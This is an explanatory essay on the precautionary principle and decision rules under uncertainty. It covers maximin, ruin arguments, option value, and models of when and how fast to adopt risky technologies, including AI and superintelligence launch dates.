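In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to identify when maximin is reasonable. He starts with a choice between two options. With the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and with the second, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second option is clearly better.

Gardiner takes his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities. She must care very little about gaining more than the minimum the cautious option guarantees. The options she rejects must have outcomes she could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the dangers must be realistic. Rawls considered maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it strongest when his conditions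 were most fully met.

The condition about gains amounts to assuming that precaution sacrifices little. You can ignore the extra $50 because it is trivial beside being shot. If the riskier option instead offered a cure for a disease that would otherwise kill you within a month, you would care a great deal about the gain, and the "guaranteed minimum" would be an early death. Gardiner's principle would then no longer apply, although the gun would be as dangerous as before.

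Stating the premise openly improves on the one-sided bet because other people can then dispute it. Gardiner believes that climate change meets the condition, since the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, are said to be "manageable within the global economic system". Sunstein replies that a country following maximin would have to spend so much, so quickly, that energy prices, unemployment and poverty would probably rise. They disagree about how much the precaution costs, and no one can work that out from a rule of choice.

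The condition holds for Gardiner's everyday example, house insurance, because the premium is small compared with the value of the house. It held reasonably well for thalidomide, because Americans already had other sedatives, and for the seven-month halt to some recombinant DNA experiments. It fails for a technology that would prevent many deaths. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases from artificial intelligence would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in health and safety.

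According to the encyclopedia, Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more broadly, so that it covers outcomes so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A precaution could then meet the condition even if it required giving up a lot. This reading is hard to apply when the precaution itself will lead to deaths, since the losses on both sides are deaths. It is plausible for extinction only if extinction is bad in a way that no number of ordinary deaths could match, and that claim needs an argument.

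Steel notes that Gardiner's principle also assumes the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe. Few pauses are certain to do that. If a pause lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 8 percent, the worst outcome is extinction with or without the pause, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one option over the other.

One repair is to choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that one version of this rule conflicts with other basic norms of choice. Suppose two designs for a machine each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The first has a 60 percent chance of a large benefit and a 30 percent chance of a small one, while the second has these chances reversed. Peterson's version treats the designs as equally acceptable because their chances of catastrophe are equal, yet everyone should choose the first. Stewart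 (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that the conflict remains even if we can't compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes.

Defenders can avoid this example by using benefits to break ties, though Stewart proves a similar result for a version of the rule that doesn't treat ties this way. The rule is also unattractive in itself, because anyone who follows it must reject a vaccine that would save millions of lives if the vaccine raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion.

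### Easy cases and hard ones

Critics also complain that Gardiner's principle is trivial. If we can remove a danger of catastrophe for $1, Sunstein says, of course we should pay. Steel adds that rules which usually disagree give the same advice in such easy cases. Suppose the outcomes are:

| | The danger is unreal | The danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 9 | 9 |
| Go ahead without it | 10 | −1,000 |

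Maximin favours the precaution. So does minimax regret, because the maximum regret is 1 with the precaution and 1,009 without it. Expected value also favours it if the probability of the danger is above 1 in 1,010. If the gain from going ahead is 2,000 instead of 10, maximin still favours the precaution, but minimax regret favours going ahead, and expected value favours the precaution only if the probability of the danger is above about two thirds.

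Gardiner hoped to work from the easy cases to a general understanding of precaution. Steel objects, convincingly, that agreement about the first table gives us no reason to follow maximin for the second table rather than one of the other rules.

Thalos doubts that precaution has a core. *There is no core to precaution* uses examples from navigation to argue that precaution consists of many separate practices, each suited to a different stage between meeting a problem and resolving it. A captain in fog, for instance, might slow down, post a lookout and plan an alternative route, and it would be odd to ask which of these was the true precaution. This describes how careful people behave better than any single formula does. But the captain must still decide whether to enter the harbour, and she can't work out from a list of good practices how much delay is worth accepting.

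Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, assesses maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and finds four limits. One is that we have to be able to tell which outcome is worst, which may be impossible if one policy threatens a unique ecosystem and the other threatens a region's livelihood. Another is that we have to exclude far-fetched scenarios, and it is difficult to find a principled place to draw the line. Under maximin, a barely credible scenario may determine the choice if it is included. Expected value is less sensitive to where the line goes because it gives such a scenario a small weight.

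Hansson also warns that the answer depends on how we frame the problem, because cautious local decisions may be reckless overall. Steel discusses the example of antibiotics, which doctors often give surgical patients to prevent infection. This may be cautious for each patient, but if doctors everywhere do it, resistant bacteria may evolve and endanger all patients. Similarly, each country that bans a risky technology may be acting cautiously, but together the bans may prolong a danger that the technology would have ended.

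The remaining limit is that a precautionary rule must consider both the worst that a technology could do and the worst that could happen without it.

### Precautions that fail their own test

Sunstein's best-known objection starts from this demand for symmetry. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he grants that a low risk of disaster may be enough to justify regulation, much as people buy smoke alarms. He objects to a strong principle that requires precautions against every plausible and serious hazard. Regulations have harmful effects too, so the principle often forbids the measures it requires. After Fukushima, it would have required Japan both to shut its reactors, because they might melt down, and to keep them running, because more expensive electricity might kill people in cold weather.

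Sunstein's objection is more damaging than Manson's, which relied on remote possibilities, because it needs only ordinary harms for which there is good evidence. So requiring a minimum standard of evidence doesn't answer it. As Steel observes, the contradiction returns whenever the harm from the precaution also meets that standard. Some defenders reply that governments have a stronger duty not to do harm than to prevent it. But a regulation is itself a government action, so that duty would count against regulating.

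The objection doesn't apply to maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes and doesn't forbid every option that has a bad one. The strong principle does have to be revised, and Steel proposes that a precaution be proportional to the threat, which he defines by two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that we should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

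Suppose we justify closing Japan's reactors by a rule against any activity that could, on some scientific evidence, kill a thousand people. The closure is itself estimated to have caused more than a thousand deaths from cold, so the same rule would forbid it, and it fails the test of consistency. Building stronger sea walls might pass the test. Steel applies the same test to the invasion of Iraq. If no version of the precautionary principle could consistently recommend the war, the principle can't justify it.

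These requirements answer the charge of contradiction, but they don't ensure that a precaution does more good than harm. If we raise the trigger from a thousand deaths to a million, closing the reactors passes the consistency test, because the deaths from cold no longer count against it. Efficiency then requires only that we choose the least burdensome precaution that works, which may still be too burdensome. Steel's looser version of proportionality, that a precaution should be as aggressive as the threat's plausibility and severity warrant, could rule out an excessive closure, but officials need at least rough estimates of the probability and the harm to apply it.

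Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, reserves the precautionary principle for cases where the evidence is too poor for cost-benefit analysis but the danger is a real possibility. Once a threat is minimally plausible, the worse it is, the less evidence Hopster requires before acting. The fear that 5G phone networks damage health doesn't meet that minimum. The danger from solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, may meet it, and then even limited evidence of catastrophic harm would be enough to hold the technology back. But refusing to use it would leave more of the warming in place, and scientists have much better evidence that warming is dangerous. Applying Hopster's rule to both options would therefore rule out both using the technology and refusing to use it, unless someone compares the two dangers.

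### A limited defence of maximin

Sunstein (2020) has since argued, in *Maximin*, that maximin is "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in some circumstances. It adds nothing when the worst case is so likely or so bad that cost-benefit analysis would also recommend eliminating it. The more interesting cases are fat tails, which Weitzman studied, and catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe* that maximin may be necessary in these cases if the worst case is disastrous enough.

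Even then, Sunstein wants officials to ask how much worse the worst case is and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, with unknown odds. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein would probably allow it. He also imagines a society that faces hundreds of potential catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends heavily to eliminate each one, it might have nothing left to deal with a lesser disaster that has a 90 percent chance of happening.

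He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case, the options offer similar gains, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses. This is sensible, but it requires roughly comparing gains and losses before deciding to ignore the probabilities. It is also hard to reconcile with his closing remark that if we end up taking too many precautions, "so be it". He has just warned that technologies may bring "miracles", and too many precautions would harm the people who needed one.

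Decision theorists can also give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the rest. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, illustrates this with a choice between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99 percent chance, success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10 percent chance, and failure at either is worth 0. Music has the slightly higher expected value, 1.00 against 0.99. A cautious person might weight success by the square of its probability:

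Law: 0.99² × 1 = 0.98
Music: 0.1² × 10 = 0.10

Law is now far better, but music would still be the better choice if success as a musician were worth more than about 98. Under maximin the careers tie because either could end in failure, and raising the value of the musician's success would not change that.

Buchak argues that climate policy should accept very costly measures against even a fairly small risk of disaster. Her method takes the cost of those measures into account, but it requires probabilities, so it can't replace maximin where there are none. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by aversion to risk than by aversion to unknown odds. If so, ignorance of the probabilities is not the main reason to give the worst case extra weight.

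### Losses that end the game

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strict rule for a narrow class of dangers. They call a loss "ruin" if nobody can recover from it, as when a gambler loses his last dollar or a species dies out. They would use cost-benefit analysis for local harms, including those from small amounts of nuclear power. But they would forbid any action suspected of risking global ruin, whatever its benefits, until scientists were nearly certain it was safe.

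An average can mislead a gambler who may go bust. Suppose he bets all his money on each toss of a coin, tripling it on heads and losing it on tails. His expected wealth grows by half with each toss. After ten tosses it is about 58 times what he started with, but he has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of having nothing. The average is high only because, in the one remaining case, he has 59,049 times his starting money.

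Taleb and colleagues apply similar reasoning to small risks that people take repeatedly. If each exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, then after n exposures the chance of ruin is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each exposure independently carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of total ruin, the cumulative chance is 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and 99 percent after about 46,000. Some writers conclude that we should treat any real risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

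That conclusion follows only if the exposures continue indefinitely and the risk does not shrink fast enough. If people learn enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 1 in 5,000. The formula also assumes that the exposures are independent, which is as doubtful for modified crops as it was for the collider's yearly risk. The argument is a strong reason to judge a long series of risks by their combined total, but it gives little reason to reject a single small risk.

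Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Their own theorem undermines this argument, since they note that meteor impacts and volcanic eruptions may have caused past mass extinctions. If such events give humanity even a constant one in a million chance of extinction each year, its expected future is a million years. Losing that future would be an immense but finite harm, so the size of the benefits still matters.

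Treating ruin as an infinite loss also makes the decision depend entirely on which dangers count as possible ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops because they can spread uncontrollably and farmers plant them over vast areas. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia objects that this scenario ignores biological constraints. It says modified genes would have to move into other crops and make them so desirable that the whole world planted them, and a new disease would then have to destroy the harvest. If the scenario counts as possible ruin, the number of children whom Golden Rice might have saved from blindness does not affect the decision, however large it is.

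The rule fares worst when refusing a technology could also lead to ruin. Suppose a technology has a one-off 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction. If it doesn't, it will permanently end another danger that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Counting only these two dangers, the chance of extinction is:

| | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
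| Never use the technology | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Use it now | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On the strict view, both options have infinite expected harm, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Taleb and colleagues suggest changing the options until none of them can lead to ruin. That is good advice when it is possible, but here every option carries some risk of ruin. If we try to minimise the chance of ruin instead, their argument about repeated exposure favours the technology, because its danger comes only once, while the danger of the other option recurs every year.

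Pausing the technology could still be justified. A ten-year pause would expose humanity to an extra 0.01 percent chance of extinction. Counting extinction alone, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the technology's own risk from 0.1 percent to below about 0.09 percent.

The result depends on how large the existing danger is. Taleb and colleagues report that major extinction events occur millions of years apart, which suggests a natural risk below one in a million a year. At that rate, we would have to refuse the technology for more than a thousand years before the natural risk added up to the technology's one-off risk, so meteors and volcanoes are little reason to hurry. A stronger case for hurrying would have to rest on dangers people create. Taleb and colleagues believe that global travel and trade have greatly increased those dangers. If they are right, refusing a technology that would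 reduce those dangers is riskier too.

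## When waiting pays because we learn

A pause can prevent a catastrophe even if it doesn't make a technology safer, because people may use the time to find out whether the technology is dangerous and cancel the launch if it is. The option value of a pause is the value of keeping the option to cancel open until they know more.

The idea comes from conservation. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers a planner who must decide whether to develop a wild area without knowing what the wilderness is worth. Building destroys the wilderness for good, but if she waits, she can still build later, when she knows more. A planner who ignores the chance to learn will build too readily, even if she is indifferent to risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

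### A two-period example

Suppose a technology can run for two periods. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100 in each period, and a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and causing a net loss of 300 in each period. Nobody can withdraw it after launch, and gains in the second period count as much as gains in the first.

| | Safe (80%) | Dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
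|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 200 | −600 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 100 | 0 | 80 |

If a period of research would reveal the truth, waiting is worth 80. The research adds 60 to the value of waiting, because there is a one in five chance that the launch would lose 300, and the research lets the official cancel it in that case. Economists call this 60 the quasi-option value. An official who forgets that she might learn something will compare only the first two rows and launch at once.

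Waiting also means giving up the gain from using the technology in the first period, which averages 20. Suppose the first period is more urgent, perhaps because the technology would treat a disease that is spreading, and call the average gain from using it in that period C. Launching now is worth C + 20 and waiting is still worth 80, so launching now is better if C is greater than 60. If C is 70, the official should launch immediately, even though the research would still be worth 60 to her if she waited.

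Waiting pays, then, only if what people learn is worth more than the cost of delay. What they learn is worth nothing if it would not change their decision. If even the dangerous version of the technology did more good than harm, the official would launch it whatever researchers found, and the wait would be a pure loss.

### Irreversibility on both sides

The example assumes that nobody can undo the launch. Suppose instead that the first period of use would reveal any danger and that officials could then withdraw the technology. Launching now would be worth 20 in the first period and 80 in the second, for a total of 100, which is better than waiting. But as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out, reversibility is a matter of degree. If withdrawal fails with probability f, launching is worth 100 − 60f, and waiting is better only if f is above one third. An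 advocate of a pause therefore has to show both that the technology might be dangerous and that withdrawing it would be difficult.

Irreversibility is also hard to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. The deaths of people waiting for a medicine that is on hold are clearly irreversible. They belong in the cost of delay, and would make C larger in the example, but adding a further penalty because they are permanent would be a mistake. The irreversibility effect concerns choices that people lose. A launch that nobody can undo gets extra weight because it removes the choice of not having the technology, and a delay deserves extra weight only if it removes a choice too.

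Some delays remove the option to launch later. A pause may become a permanent ban, or the people who know how to build the technology may leave for other work. Suppose there is a chance r that the pause never ends, even if the research shows that the technology is safe. Waiting is then worth 80 × (1 − r). If C is 20, launching now is worth 40, which is better than waiting when r is above 1/2. If C is 50, launching now is worth 70, which is better when r is above 1/8.

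Precautions can be irreversible as well. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, lists sunk investments beside global warming and damaged ecosystems as irreversible changes whose future costs and benefits are uncertain. Suppose a factory's smoke has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it does 100 of damage in each of two periods. A filter would prevent the damage, but it costs 30 and cannot be resold. Installing it now is worth 2 × 20 − 30 = 10. Waiting one period to learn whether the smoke is harmful, and installing the filter only if it is, is worth 0.2 × (100 − 30) = 14. The owner should therefore wait, even though this means going without the precaution in the first period.

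The economists Robert Pindyck and Charles Kolstad studied this conflict in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the science is settled. Power stations and factories built to cut emissions also last a long time, and their owners cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. A government cannot tell from option value alone which reason is stronger. A pause in launching a technology often has the advantage of being easy to reverse, because officials can lift it with a signature. Closing something that already exists may be harder to undo. Germany could not just switch its nuclear plants back on once it had begun to dismantle them.

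### When better information calls for more caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied simple choices, such as whether to build, but many real choices are about how much to do. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out a general condition for when the prospect of better information should make people do less today.

Let x be how widely people use the technology today, and p the probability of danger that they will assign tomorrow, after seeing new evidence. Let J(x, p) be the best result they can then expect from tomorrow onwards. Epstein's condition uses a graph, plotted against p, of how much J changes when x increases slightly. If the graph bends downwards (is concave), the best x today is smaller when people expect better information tomorrow, and if it bends upwards (is convex), the best x is larger. If it does neither, the effect of better information varies from case to case.

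In the two-period example, the technology is worth using as long as p is below 25 percent. If tomorrow's evidence puts p below that, people will use the technology everywhere, so having used it a little more widely today will make no difference tomorrow. If the evidence puts p above 25 percent, they will be stuck with whatever they launched, and each extra bit does more harm the higher p is. The graph of this effect against p therefore bends downwards, staying flat at zero up to 25 percent and then sloping down. People who expect news should launch less, because bad news would make an early launch more harmful tomorrow and good news wouldn't make it more useful.

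The condition often fails when people can adjust gradually. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, analysed a good that may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how severe that damage would be. They found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence, which measures how much an uncertain future makes them save, is more than twice their risk aversion. In the most common model of welfare, this requires a risk aversion below 1. Martin and Pindyck used values of 2 and 4 in their table of seven catastrophes. At those values, people who expect to learn more should make a smaller sacrifice now, because they will be able to respond better later and so need to save less for a less threatening future.

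Economists disagree about how often the irreversibility effect holds. In a book chapter, Gollier and Treich say that the advice to keep more flexibility under uncertainty has a weak economic basis because other effects interfere. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists think, including whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. It accepts that the effect fails if people strongly resist shifting consumption over time.

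Expecting to know more in ten years is a good reason to put off an irreversible, all-or-nothing launch. It is a much weaker guide to how much to spend on prevention, because it can support spending either more or less now.

### Where the information comes from

All of this assumes that people learn something while they wait. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if they can't resolve their ignorance. In the two-period example, suppose the research has only a chance s of finding the danger if there is one. Waiting is then worth 20 + 60s instead of 80, and it beats launching now only if s is above one third. If a government announces a pause without funding any research, s may be closer to 0.

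Research can reveal some dangers before anyone uses a technology. Engineers can load a bridge until it fails, and toxicologists can test a chemical on cells. Other dangers appear only in use, as engineers found with airbags. People who halt a technology also learn more if others keep using it, as Europeans did with thalidomide.

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described a dilemma that follows from learning by use. While a technology is new, people could easily change or stop it, but they can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see them, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. If only use reveals the effects, people learn nothing about them by stopping early, though supporters of precaution often cite the dilemma as a reason to do so. Collingridge recommended introducing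 technologies in small steps and designing them to be flexible, so that people could correct their mistakes cheaply.

### Two models that disagree about adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology (they have generative AI in mind) may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

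In the numerical example, people start with a 20 percent probability that a disaster lies ahead. If one does, it takes 20 years on average to appear. By the model's formula, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 uneventful years and 3 percent after 40. Each sector has an even chance of being unable to switch back to the old technology, and the harm ranges from one to five times the sector's output. The best policy is to let the sectors with the least potential for harm switch to the new technology first. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6 percent and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8 percent.

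In the model, the later stages of adoption should take longer when the technology improves faster. A more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, so faster growth makes the potential disaster grow faster too. Faster growth also moves more of the benefit into the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less compared with the total. The first sectors, however, should switch sooner with the faster-growing technology, after about 9 years by the same formula, compared with about 18 for the slower one. Society loses little by waiting that long because the new technology starts out no better than the old. If it were much better from its first day, society would lose more by waiting, and the best adoption would be quicker.

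The case for a slow rollout depends even more on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they leave learning from use to future work.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a paper that the journal *Economic Policy* published the following year, changed that assumption. In his two-period model, a danger comes to light only if people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely that they notice. If half the economy uses a dangerous technology in the first period, there is a 50 percent chance of finding out before the second. He calls the alternative, in which time alone brings the answer, "lab learning". His results for how the chance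 to learn affects adoption in the first period are:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| People learn in the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Here, an optimist would adopt the technology on present evidence and a pessimist would not. The earlier example, with a reversible launch and a 35 percent chance of danger, illustrates the top row. Launching loses 40 on average in the first period, but it shows whether the technology is safe, and continuing only if it is safe gains 65 in the second. A pessimist should therefore launch it everywhere to find out.

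If the launch is irreversible, partial adoption can be best. The table below gives the expected value of three policies, again with a 20 percent chance of danger. Harm is proportional to how widely people use the technology, and if they find no danger, they use it everywhere in the second period.

| First-period policy | Research reveals the danger | Only use reveals the danger | Nothing reveals it |
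|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Launch in two thirds of the economy | 53 | 47 | 33 |
| Full pause | 80 | 20 | 20 |

If research reveals the danger, a full pause is the best policy. If only use reveals it, a full pause is the worst policy and launching in two thirds of the economy is the best, because it balances the chance of noticing the danger against the amount of harm that people could not undo. The technology is the same in every column, so even someone who knew every benefit, harm and probability in the example would need to know how people would learn of the danger before choosing a policy.

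The more realistic assumption depends on the danger. Gans notes that lab tests work well when lab conditions resemble those outside, as with drugs and building materials. They work less well when the effects depend on how people respond. In a test, a generative AI system may seem harmful to education because it makes essays hard to mark, even if teachers and students would eventually find good uses for it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

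His model is much less helpful when the danger is not proportional to use. If any use of a technology could start an uncontrollable epidemic, launching it in two thirds of the economy would bring two thirds of the benefit and all of the danger. Evidence about an extinction risk is useful only if it arrives before the catastrophe, from research or smaller accidents.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

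Regulators rarely know which kind of learning they face, and a company may know more than they do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both problems. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm and the regulator learn as the scale increases and as time passes, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also more willing than society to take the risk of scaling up, either because it captures more of the gains or because it bears less of the harm.

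The regulator's best rule is an adaptive cap on the firm's use of the technology. She works out how fast she would scale it up if she controlled it herself and had only her own information, and that path sets the cap at each date. The firm may choose any level up to the cap without paying tax. When new evidence arrives, she recalculates the path and moves the cap to match. In the example above, if the danger could be discovered only through use, she would cap use at two thirds of the economy in the first period. She would then raise the cap to the whole economy if no danger appeared, or leave it at two thirds if one did.

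Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm is keener on the gamble than society is. They prove that no other rule has a better worst case, however much keener the firm is and whatever it may know or learn. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and she gets the result she would have achieved by controlling the technology herself. A better-informed firm may choose to stop below the cap. This does no harm on average, because a risk that makes the keener firm hesitate is one that society should want to avoid too.

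The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule later. This matters because a firm that expects her to give way may act to make her do so sooner. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has both this property and the best worst case.

The guarantee is about average results, so it does not make the technology safe. The regulator's path also depends on her estimates of the benefits, the harm and the starting probability of danger. If she underestimates the harm, she will set the cap too high, and the firm will have an incentive to use the extra room. The model has only one firm, so it does not cover a rival in another country that ignores the cap. It also does not cover a firm that is more cautious than society, such as a drug company that withholds a valuable medicine for fear of lawsuits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the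 limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### A date, a rollout or a test

A regulator who wants to learn more before a full launch can pause the technology for a fixed period, release it gradually, or pause it until it passes a test. The best choice depends on what she expects to learn and when.

A fixed pause works well if we know how long the research will take, as with a drug trial of a set length. It also limits the delay in advance. But suppose researchers are equally likely to take one year or five to find out whether a technology is dangerous. A three-year pause then lasts two years too long in the first case and ends two years too early in the second. A pause that ends when researchers have the answer also lasts three years on average, and nobody has to launch the technology without knowing whether it is dangerous.

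That pause is better only if somebody has a test that can show whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose the test always passes a safe technology but misses a dangerous one 30 percent of the time. A pass lowers the probability of danger from 20 percent to about 7 percent, which is low enough to launch in the two-period example but would be far too high if the danger were human extinction. Developers may also learn to pass the test without removing the danger, which makes a pass weaker evidence. If no test exists, the pause has no end, like the halt in the World Charter for Nature.

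A regulator also has to choose between fixing the date when a delay ends, which leaves the remaining danger uncertain, and fixing the acceptable danger, which leaves the length of the delay uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that she can promise to limit both only if she can be sure that safety research is productive enough to bring the danger down in time.

Gradual rollout lets people learn about dangers that appear only in use while they enjoy some of the benefits. It works well when harms appear quickly and stay small while few people use the technology. It would have worked badly for asbestos, which causes diseases that take decades to develop, so a cautious ten-year rollout might have ended with asbestos in every building. Regulators have to wait for the evidence from each stage before the next one begins.

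These designs can work together. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether to allow an AI system's immediate release or require a limited trial, and then use the results of any trial to release or withdraw it. Medicine has long combined such designs. Researchers test a new drug on cells and animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds or thousands of patients, and the drug must pass each stage before it moves to the next. Some volunteers have died, but the method is still a good one because a dangerous drug harms only the people who take it, and doctors can stop giving it.

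## How long to wait: models of the best launch date

If each year of research makes a technology a little safer, people have to decide when to launch it as well as whether to. Waiting another year lowers the chance that the launch ends in disaster, but it also exposes people to another year of the background hazard, the chance of death or disaster while they do without the technology. A patient who needs a dangerous heart operation has the same problem if surgeons are getting better at it, because the operation will be safer next year but she may die before then.

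### Binder's rule

Binder (2021) applied this reasoning to superintelligence in a very simple model. Each year, humanity faces a background hazard h of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. A successful launch of superintelligence ends those dangers for good, and a failed one kills everyone. People choose the launch date that makes a good outcome most likely. As Bostrom summarises the result, they should launch when the annual percentage growth in the chance of success has fallen to h.

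Suppose the background hazard is 1 percent a year. If another year of research would raise the chance of success from 80 to 84 percent, a relative gain of 5 percent, waiting is worth the 1 percent chance of dying first. If it would raise the chance only from 98 to 98.5 percent, the relative gain is about half a percent, which is less than the hazard, so it is better to launch now.

When the risk of a failed launch falls at a steady rate r, people should wait until that risk reaches h / (h + r), where h is the yearly background hazard. Say the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth every year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, they should launch after 38 years, when the risk is about 0.9 percent. With a hazard of 1 percent, they should launch after 17 years, at a risk of about 9 percent.

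A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole, so it may have reason to launch earlier than would be best for everyone. Binder concludes from this that publishing a new safety technique could make extinction more likely, if the technique makes a launch safe enough to tempt such a government but still too dangerous for the rest of the world.

### Ordinary death as the hazard

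Bostrom's working paper on superintelligence weighs the same trade-off with a much larger background hazard. He counts only the interests of people now alive, a restriction that many of his readers reject. The hazard is then these people's risk of death from any cause, which is about 2.5 percent a year if they have 40 years left on average.

His 97 percent limit on acceptable risk applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. The 40 years are roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age, and the 1,400 years after a successful launch follow from a yearly death rate of about 0.07 percent. In general, an immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x increases the quality-adjusted life that people can expect if

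x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ measure how good life is before and after it. If life becomes ten times better, the limit rises to 99.7 percent.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette because a player can put the gun down and live, whereas everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. Even so, patients can often postpone surgery until it is safer.

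### The formula for the best date

To find the best date, Bostrom adds safety research that lowers the risk every year. Besides the two death rates, his formula uses these quantities:

- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- g is the fraction by which research lowers that chance each year.
- r = −ln(1 − g) is the same rate in continuous form. If g is 10 percent, r is about 0.105.
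- t is the number of years until the launch.

The remaining years of life that people can expect are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the years they can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Now imagine putting the launch off by one more day. Everyone who survives gains a day of ordinary life and a slightly safer launch. But some people die that day and lose their chance of a very long life. While the risk is high, the extra safety is worth more than those deaths. As the risk falls, research has less of it left to remove, so each day of waiting achieves less, while people keep dying at the same rate. The gains and losses balance when the remaining risk has fallen to

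p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The best wait is the time it takes for the risk to fall from p₀ to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough that launching at once is best. The table gives the best wait for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
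|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31.4 years corrects a slip in Bostrom's own table, which one of his readers found by recalculating it.)

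If research achieves nothing, r is zero and p* is 97 percent, the same limit as when the only choice is to launch now or never. Anyone who quotes 97 percent as the risk living people should accept is therefore assuming that a delay would never make the launch safer. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk falls to 19 percent.

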